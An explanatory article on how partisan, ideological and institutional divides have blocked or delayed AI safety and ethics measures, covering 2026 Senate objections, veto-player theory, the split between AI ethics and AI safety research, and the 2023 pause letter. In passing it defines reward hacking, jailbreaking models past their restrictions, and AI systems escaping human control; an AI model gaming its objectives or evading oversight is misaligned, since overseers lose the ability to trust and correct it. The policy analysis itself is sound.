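# How political and ideological divides have blocked or delayed AI safety and ethics measures

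## How a disagreement can stop a measure that most people want

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the United States Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure in which one objection is enough to stop a bill. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

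Political and ideological divides have blocked, delayed or weakened many attempts to make artificial intelligence safer or fairer in legislatures, among researchers and in talks between governments. Often, nearly everyone involved said that something should be done. In the autumn of 2026, for example, polls showed that most Americans wanted more regulation of AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day after Cruz's objection, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% said that government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

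Such answers can be easy to give, since respondents give up nothing by favouring safety. But Quinnipiac asked about a trade-off, and a large majority still wanted independent benchmarks even if these slowed development, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). However, 69% of the same respondents also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and nobody knows how they would rank the two. Legislatures also have to vote on specific proposals, such as a particular board with particular powers, which people who want standards may not support.

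### Safety, ethics and three kinds of divide

AI safety is research and policy aimed at preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including a loss of human control over them. AI ethics is research and policy aimed at fairness, accountability and the harms AI does to people now, such as a hiring program that scores women below equally qualified men. The two fields overlap (a duty to report accidents could serve both), but their researchers have often been at odds. Much of the recent legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One worry about them is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

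An ideological divide is a disagreement about values, or about which risks are real and matter most. A political divide is a contest for power between parties, factions or governments. It can persist even when the sides agree fully about the risks, because each may still want to deny the other a victory. A structural divide is a separation that institutions create. For example, two groups of researchers with different funders and conferences may rarely read each other's work, and a state legislature and a national one may each believe it has the authority to regulate AI.

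In practice the three overlap, but it still matters which one stopped a given measure, because each has different remedies. New evidence about a risk might change an ideological opponent's mind, but it won't resolve a dispute between two committees that both claim the same bill.

### From a divide to a delay

A divide can stop a law only through some mechanism, and six mechanisms come up repeatedly.

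Sometimes the parties never agree on what the problem is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, yet Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Claims Journal reports that 72% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Someone afraid of losing control over AI will want models tested before release, someone afraid of criminals will care more about who gets access, and a neighbour of the data centre wants a planning decision. A pollster can count all three as supporters of regulation, even though they might not agree on what a bill should contain.

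A measure can also reach a veto point, a stage at which one actor can stop it. Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* that a request for unanimous consent in the Senate fails if any senator objects. Some international bodies decide by consensus, so any participant can block a decision by objecting.

Issue linkage means making agreement on one question depend on agreement on another. In the United States, AI safety is usually linked to pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. A House draft from June 2026 included a three-year pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes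 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On either draft, a legislator who wants both the safety rules and the state laws has to vote against one of them.

Dilution means weakening a text to win the last few supporters. It is hard for outsiders to prove because they would need to know what could have passed otherwise. One safety group complained that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft may have been diluted, or its two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, may never have wanted it to do more.

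Postponing a measure doesn't require anyone to vote against it. Cruz was also negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On the day of his objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported those talks at a standstill, with no committee action before the November election.

Finally, a voluntary commitment by companies or governments, which no court or regulator can enforce, can take the place of a law. President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed one at the White House on the day Warner's bill failed. It covered outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls, and included a statement that turning such steps into law might make sense "over time". Such a commitment can become the basis for a law or the reason nobody writes one, and it is hard to tell which when it is signed.

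### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the standard account of how vetoes produce standstill. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) defines a veto player as a person or body that has to agree before policy can change. Some veto players are institutional, such as the House, the Senate and the president, whose agreement the US constitution requires for ordinary legislation. Others are partisan, such as the parties in a European coalition government, any of which can refuse to agree.

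Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives each veto player an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and assumes that a player prefers whichever of two policies is nearer to that point. A proposal can replace the existing law only if it is nearer than that law to every veto player's ideal point. The proposals that pass this test form the "winset" of the status quo. If the winset is empty, the existing law stays in place even if everybody is unhappy with it.

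This example uses an invented scale of strictness from 0 (no rules for AI) to 10 (a ban on new frontier models). Three parties each hold a veto. The light-touch party's ideal point is 2, the moderate party's is 6 and the strict party's is 9. A party with ideal point *i* will accept a new law *x* in place of the current law *s* only if *x* is closer to *i* than *s* is, or |*x* − *i*| < |*s* − *i*|.

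| | Current law at 0 | Current law at 1 | Current law at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-touch party (2) accepts | between 0 and 4 | between 1 and 3 | between 1 and 3 |
| Moderate party (6) accepts | anything above 0 | anything above 1 | between 3 and 9 |
| Strict party (9) accepts | anything above 0 | anything above 1 | anything above 3 |
| All three accept | between 0 and 4 | between 1 and 3 | nothing |

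If there is no law, the three parties could agree on a wide range of laws. If the law is already at 3, they cannot agree on any change, however small, because the light-touch party wants a weaker law and the other two want one at least twice as strict.

The result also depends on who writes the proposal. Starting from 0, a light-touch party that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will get exactly the 2 it wants, while a strict party in the same position can push the result to just under 4. Tsebelis calls the player with this power the agenda setter. A modest law can also prevent a stricter one. If the parties pass a 3 as a first step, they will never agree on a second unless their preferences change, although nobody can repeal the first one either. If an accident moved the light-touch party's ideal point from 2 to 5, anything between 3 and 7 would become possible.

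Removing the moderate party's veto changes nothing, because any change that suits both the light-touch party and the strict party also suits the moderate party. Tsebelis says that the outer players "absorb" its veto. Simply counting vetoes can therefore mislead. So can blaming only the party that publicly refuses, because another party might have blocked the measure anyway. Suppose a fourth party with a veto has its ideal point at 2.5. Removing the light-touch party would then raise the strictest possible law only from 4 to 5.

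Tsebelis's best real-world example is the European Union, where for years every government in the Council of Ministers had a veto in practice. The Single European Act, signed in 1987 by his account, introduced qualified majority voting, and hundreds of laws followed within five years. Governments that agree to give up their vetoes presumably want some laws passed, so the new rule doesn't explain the whole increase, but the increase was large and consistent with his theory. Evidence from the United States fits the theory less well. David Mayhew, another political scientist, found that the country passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when the parties shared control. If distance between veto players matters, one would expect fewer laws under shared control. Tsebelis answers that the Senate needs three-fifths of its members to end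 a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. The minority party nearly always has enough seats to stop a major bill, so on his reading control in Washington is always divided.

The theory in *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) leaves out cases in which a player accepts a policy it dislikes in exchange for something else, such as a factory in the district or a concession on another bill, though such deals are common in politics. Its basic count of veto players also omits courts and powerful individuals. The calculation treats preferences as fixed and known, so it cannot account for persuasion or bluffing.

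A single scale of strictness is a further simplification, though not always a bad one. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described senators at odds over how far an AI safety law should go, a dispute that fits on one scale. Pre-emption adds a second scale, which can break the deadlock. In this example, the current law stays at 3 for strictness and is at 0 on a pre-emption scale that runs from 0 (states keep all their AI laws) to 10 (they lose them all). The light-touch party wants 10 on this new scale and the other two want 0. If distance is measured in a straight line across both scales, as Tsebelis does, a package of strictness 5 and pre-emption 2 brings all three parties closer to what they want than the current law does. A package of strictness 5 and pre-emption 10 pleases the light-touch party but loses the support of the other two. Issue linkage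 can therefore help a stuck bill pass or cause it to fail, depending on how much the side linking the issues demands.

### Four questions for every case

To blame a divide for a missing law is to make a claim about cause, and a loud quarrel shortly before a failure is weak evidence for it. Four questions help:

1. What had people agreed on?
2. Where did the measure stop?
3. Who stopped it, and what reason did they give?
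4. Would it have passed without the divide?

On 16 September 2026, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance by unanimous consent a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which stopped the bill on the Senate floor. He argued that its open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. The two agreed that the risk deserved attention, since Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study it. The disagreement was therefore not between parties. It is uncertain whether the bill would have become law without Paul's objection, because the House and the president would still have had to agree.

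That last question is nearly always the hardest to answer. Comparing similar measures helps most, because if one passed somewhere despite the same divide, the divide alone cannot explain why the other failed.

Other explanations for a blocked or delayed measure also need testing. The most obvious is commercial interest. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked the Senate whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would really restrain themselves. Companies may fight a rule, or they may help write one that suits them, which critics call regulatory capture. Technical uncertainty may also stop a measure, since legislators cannot easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. A measure may also be badly drafted, or time may run out. Warner made his request in the week the Senate left Washington, and he expected Congress to stay away until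 after the election.

These explanations can be true alongside a political divide, and sometimes the divide is part of how they take effect. A company that opposes a bill because of its cost will look for legislators who oppose it on principle. Stated reasons are therefore tricky evidence, because the reasons an objector gives in public may not be the ones behind the objection.

### When an objection is useful

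Not every blocked measure is a loss. Tsebelis takes no side on whether standstill is good. He points out that people will like a system that protects existing law if they like that law, and will want one that can change it quickly if they don't. He cites research by Witold Henisz, who found higher growth and investment in countries where governments cannot easily change the economic rules.

The older argument for vetoes is that they guard against error and abuse. Montesquieu thought that two legislative chambers protect liberty because each can refuse the other. James Madison added that a "sinister" scheme is less likely to get through both when they differ more. On that view, goodwill cannot replace disagreement, because people who share an outlook tend to miss the same mistakes. The argument applies fairly well to AI. A rule written for one kind of system may fit the next kind badly, and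 if the parties are as far apart as in the example above, a bad rule at 3 is as hard to remove as a good one.

Paul asked Kennedy whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy had said that the duty would fall on advanced models, so the strength of Paul's objection depends on how the bill defined "advanced". A narrower definition might have resolved it, but neither man pursued one. Paul proposed a study, and Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could mean more delay.

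## The split between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

Legislators who want expert advice on AI will find two research communities that have different concerns and have often been rude about each other. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson moved into AI safety in 2022, he had only just learned that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were separate fields. He told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells this story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but not by as much as one would hope.

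If this split has delayed any laws, it probably did so in one of two ways. Experts who disagree about the problem may leave legislators unsure what to solve. A politician who dislikes a safety bill can also quote an ethics researcher against it, or quote a safety researcher against an ethics bill.

### Where the two communities came from

AI safety began with people who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than humans. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, reframed the concern as a list of engineering problems. One was reward hacking,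 in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Another was scalable oversight, or how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot fully check.

AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and out of science and technology studies, the social study of how people make and use technology. Its two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), began in 2018.

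If a hiring program underrates women, a safety researcher would probably say that its designers gave it the wrong objective, such as finding people who resemble past employees. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask who chose the data, who profits from the program and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. These diagnoses are compatible, but they lead to different rules, such as a test before release for the first and a right of appeal for the second.

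*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces many of the later arguments to a disagreement about how likely it is that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think they will, while ethics researchers think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. New evidence could settle the disagreement about probability, but not the one about values.

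The dispute drew press coverage in March 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models and ethics researchers objected that it focused on speculative risks. Journalists began asking about a schism between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The linguist Emily Bender called that framing ahistorical in an essay that OODA Loop reposted. She has a point, since "schism" implies that the two groups were once united.

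### The distraction argument

Critics of AI safety most often argue that focusing on existential risk takes attention and money from present harms. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. *AI and the falling sky* adds that the technology executives who lead the public debate on ethics have a conflict of interest, because they also sell the technology.

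Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the argument into premises so that they could test it. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate the policy debate while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
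- Politicians write proposals about future AI.

A second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect attributed to talk of existential risk exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it attracted the money and also set off the worry. Executives have a prominent voice in AI policy, but they also had one in tobacco and energy policy, where talk of extinction played no part. A company that frightened people on purpose would also be taking a risk, because frightened voters may ask for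 more regulation.

Bristow and colleagues take the corporate motive more seriously. A company that warns of extinction advertises how powerful its product is, and it can ask for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it sells. Researchers who sincerely believe the warning may still be helping the company. Whether that is a good reason to keep quiet depends on whether the warning is true, and the critics disagree about this with those who fear extinction.

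The effect on politicians matters most for legislation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians did not drop present harms, but not how many more bills on bias would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is what the critics need to know. Critics may also give the verdict slightly less weight because co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias and toxic text from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about existential risk, so anyone funding both from one budget has to choose.

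Häggström describes AI ethics and AI safety as neighbouring fields that draw on a common pool of attention. If the pool is fixed, one field can gain attention only by taking it from the other, but publicity for one may also enlarge the pool. Suppose that ethics starts with 60 units of attention and safety with 40. If the total stays at 100 and safety rises to 60, ethics falls to 40. If frightening headlines raise the total to 160 and safety takes 90, ethics has 70, which is more than before even though its share has dropped from 60% to 44%. Ethics researchers would then see safety everywhere and could honestly report that it had crowded them out, even though their own field had gained attention.

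Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected them from both sides. Safety researchers rarely objected to ethics work itself and mostly resented being told to stop their own. Häggström places himself mainly on the safety side, but later data support his finding.

### The charge that ethics is too vague

Ethics researchers face their own complaint, that nobody can implement what they ask for. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. An engineer told to make a model "just" or "inclusive" doesn't know what to change, and a court would have similar trouble with a statute that used those words.

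This charge is no longer true in general. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites audits that detect bias, datasheets that document where training data came from, and model cards, which briefly describe a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups. A regulator can require any of these. Fairness can also be measured as a number. If a program recommends 30% of the men who apply and 18% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6, and a law could set a minimum ratio, such as 0.8.

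Someone still has to choose the measure and the minimum, and that choice is political. But safety has the same difficulty. A law requiring developers to align their models would be at least as vague as one requiring them to make their models fair. Bristow and colleagues note that "aligned" can mean aligned with people's goals, interests, stated preferences or values, and that these can conflict. Häggström, who thinks the problem is urgent, wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

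### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, mostly large ones on machine learning and language processing, plus FAccT, AIES and the security conference SaTML. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on hand-labelled papers, keywords alone had false positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442. Two human annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

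Each paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the number of keywords it matches from the safety and ethics lists combined. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure" safety, those that score 0 are "pure" ethics, and the rest are "mixed". There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers. Each author also has a score, based on all their papers together.

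The main result concerns homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same camp. The following example uses an invented network of 213 links, with 100 between safety researchers, 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two camps.

| Homophily | Calculation | Example | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | (100 + 77) / 213 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Safety researchers | 100 / (100 + 36) | 73.5% | 73.5% |
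| Ethics researchers | 77 / (77 + 36) | 68.1% | 68.2% |

The figure for the whole network is higher than for either camp because the 36 cross links count once in the first row and again in each of the other two. If people in this example chose co-authors without regard to camp, about 51% of links would fall within a single camp, so 83.1% looks like strong separation.

However, the network includes only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them publish on both AI ethics and AI safety. It is odd that such a network is so segregated.

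The example has two groups and reproduces all three published figures, so the calculation apparently had no third group for mixed authors. Leaving them out wouldn't work either, because a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers. The two could never have written a paper together, and homophily would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to whichever side supplied more of the author's keywords. An author with 60% safety and 40% ethics keywords would then count as a safety researcher, and a paper on both subjects by two such authors would count as a link within the safety camp.

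The 83.1% figure is also partly circular. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count toward both of their labels, so their labels tend to match even if neither prefers to work within their own camp. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance by randomly shuffling the labels among authors. Shuffling removes both this automatic matching and any real preference for one's own camp, so the test cannot separate their effects. The true separation is probably smaller than 83.1% suggests. Still, the split among the papers themselves is hard to dismiss, since fewer than one in ten matched keywords from both lists.

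The abstract also reports that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but in the results this figure describes authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two camps. With the safety and ethics labels randomly shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected people lie on most of the short paths in almost any network, so this is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. Roytburg and Miller call the bridges extremely fragile because the figure falls to 50.8% when they remove the 200 best-connected authors, but with shuffled labels it also falls, to 47.5%.

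Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher can reach each other within five steps, against 21.5% expected by chance. This is a better sign of distance between the two groups, but ethics researchers are also loosely connected to each other, with only 15.0% of their pairs within five steps.

The keywords also affect what "safety" means here. They include jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), testing, validation and explainability, which need not concern extinction. In a separate set of 2,182 safety papers, *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 28, or 1.3%, on catastrophic risk. Much of the separation is therefore between people who study attacks on chatbots and people who study bias, and they may not be quarrelling at all.

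Leaving out preprints, papers posted online before peer review, probably makes the gap between the two groups look smaller. Safety researchers often publish new work as preprints and blog posts, so the conference papers may miss the people who worry most about extinction and have the least contact with ethics.

### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did include preprints. They collected 3,555 papers. Of these, 1,775 came from FAccT and AIES, and 1,780 were safety papers from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it combines the two fields' ideas). Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and 3 and 4 as high, so each paper falls into one of four modes. The numbers below exclude 19 papers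 whose full text was unavailable.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of AI safety and AI ethics papers as disengaged from the other field. They define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields, but their scale measures only how much a paper discusses the other field. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and it still counts as low if it does so in passing. A paper on how a robot should explore a room safely can therefore score low because its author had no reason to discuss facial recognition. Interviews would be needed to find out how much of the disengagement is deliberate.

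To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in a rare mode. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower pair of figures is the better guide to how reliable the scores are, because the higher pair was calculated after the researchers had seen the model's reasons.

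Only 32 of more than 3,500 papers attack the other field's framing, so the hostility that Aaronson described exists mainly outside research papers. About 26 of the 32 come from the ethics side (1.48% of ethics papers against 0.34% of safety papers), which fits Häggström's impression. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, though mostly in passing.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers say little to each other, but they study many of the same topics. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, how to learn people's preferences, and how weak governance makes harm more likely. They often ask different questions about the same topic. On explaining decisions, for example, ethics researchers ask whether someone refused a loan gets a usable explanation, while safety researchers ask whether engineers can detect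 a dangerous plan inside the model.

The two fields rarely work together on technical robustness, which is a topic in 20% of the disengaged papers and in none of the 59 bridging papers. This is unfortunate because safeguards can interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which filters against toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. A law that required such filters without addressing the bias would reduce toxic language but make predictions less fair, and it would take experts from both fields to notice the problem.

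### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people (3,000 in February, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June). Half of the May participants were in Britain, and all the others were American. Each participant read five headlines, with their opening lines, on AI's existential risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content.

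Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of present harms.

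| Rating of present harms | Effect in the earlier experiment | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six effects are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument implies. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the +0.18 effect remained clearly significant. The −0.42 effect, the only one that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

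This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening headlines make readers forget about bias and job losses. But a rating scale lets people report concern about every risk at once. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the experiments measured opinions, not how anyone allocated a budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

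### Money and legislators' time

The critics complained mostly about funders and regulators, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle the question for either group. There is much less evidence about these groups.

Häggström discusses an early tally of search interest, funding and similar measures, which pointed to a substantial net gain for AI ethics in the months after the warnings of spring 2023. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years to give people a stake in the future of AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Only part of that will reach AI ethics researchers, since the coalition also covers the arts, education and security. Still, funders have clearly not stopped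 supporting work on present harms. No one knows whether they would have given more without the talk of extinction.

Research attention may have shifted from AI ethics to AI safety. *Whose Safety?* reports that safety is overtaking ethics at mainstream venues and that none of the 2,182 safety papers in its sample names Black communities. Documented harms to these communities mostly appear as "bias" in the ethics literature. If developers base their tests on safety research, they may not test for those harms. This is a serious concern, and a stronger one than the usual argument that extinction risk distracts from present harms. But only 1.3% of safety papers address catastrophic risk, so research on jailbreaks is more likely than research on extinction to have displaced work on those harms.

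The best evidence of whether legislators' priorities changed would be a record of what they worked on before and after the spring of 2023. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) counts federal documents by the kind of risk they cover, from unfair discrimination to the loss of human agency, and a series of such counts over time would be a fair test. Committees in the American states seem to have focused on present concerns. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that they cited privacy, misuse, overreliance and lost jobs, but discussed risks of any kind in far less depth than benefits. Interest in AI's benefits may therefore be drawing attention away from the concerns of both ethics and safety researchers.

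On this evidence a large distraction effect looks unlikely. A small one could easily have escaped notice.

### Are there really two camps?

Bristow and colleagues think the two-camp picture is false. People also disagree about whether recent progress in AI is a real leap, whether developers should publish their models for anyone to use, and whether AI companies have too much power, and someone's answer to one question doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. The two-camp picture leaves out open-source developers, security specialists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and much of the world outside rich countries. People on both the political left and right worry about uncontrollable AI.

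*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that experts are not split into two solid camps. It surveyed 272 experts, asking each to pick three top concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Two solid camps would probably have produced two peaks, perhaps at discrimination and loss of control, but neither was in the top three.

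This is more compatible with the co-authorship results than it seems, because people can hold a wide range of opinions and still write papers mainly with colleagues from their own conferences. If so, the divide is more structural than ideological, and shared institutions might narrow it more than another debate about extinction would.

The main attempt so far to bring the two fields together is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body with its own conference. Roytburg and Miller published their study in its proceedings in 2026 and complained that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want review panels drawn from both fields, and benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who are more cautious, recommend sharing problems but leave open whether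 the communities or their philosophies should merge, since forcing them together could hide disagreements that should stay visible.

Other researchers look for harms that concern both fields. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse, so reducing those harms also reduces the risks. If so, the goals of ethics and safety researchers compete less than the researchers think.

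### Has the split affected any law?

None of these studies measured an effect on legislation, though Roytburg and Miller claim that the division has spread into global policy. As examples, they criticize an international report on AI safety for neglecting bias and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics for ignoring catastrophic risk. Neither document is a law, and each roughly covers the subject named in its title.

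Researchers cannot block a bill themselves, so their disagreement affects legislation only if legislators act on it. The House of Lords has made the distraction argument, calling apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warning that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. This is evidence that the argument has influenced what politicians say, but it does not show that any measure failed because of it. Rand Paul stopped the kill-switch bill in the Senate without help from either research community.

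There is also evidence that the split need not block AI measures. Bristow and colleagues find that the two communities support many of the same policies. As an example of cooperation, they cite an open letter that asked the European Union to include general-purpose AI in its AI Act. The Union passed the Act, with rules for such models, in 2024, a year after the quarrel over the pause letter. Independent audits are another shared demand, and a legislator who wanted the backing of both communities could start with them. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME in 2023 that audits, which had exposed bias in facial recognition, could also catch systems that escape human control.

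## Calls to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was the first widely noticed request to slow AI down. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model at the time, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, and the Musk Foundation is one of its major donors, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Elon Musk signed the letter, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It had more than 2,000 signatories within days, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their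 research*.

OpenAI had written that the most advanced projects might one day need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. The signatories of a petition to pause AI training quoted this and answered, "That point is now". Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints the passage.

The letter also cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which had warned of the biases and costs of ever larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replying that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They also wanted regulation, and some of their demands matched the letter's.

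| Demand | Pause letter | "Stochastic Parrots" authors |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month halt to training the strongest models | Yes | No |
| Labels or watermarks for synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Companies answer for harm | Yes, through liability | Yes, for what their systems produce |
| A new regulator for AI | Yes | Not asked for |
| Tracking of large computing facilities | Yes | Not asked for |
| Disclosure of training data | Not asked for | Yes |
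| Protection of exploited workers | Not asked for | Yes |

Both groups also thought unelected technology executives should not make these decisions. A legislator could have drafted a bill on watermarks and liability and asked both groups for support. But the groups disagreed about why such a bill was urgent. The critics thought talk of "powerful digital minds" was fearmongering and would help the companies selling AI.

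Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, made a more technical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In December 2026, laboratories were still arguing about how to measure a model's power.

No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, later wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei isn't a neutral judge, because his company would have had to stop too, but it is fair to ask what researchers would have done with the six months. Legislators could have used the time, since setting up a regulator doesn't require a stronger model.

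### Two short statements

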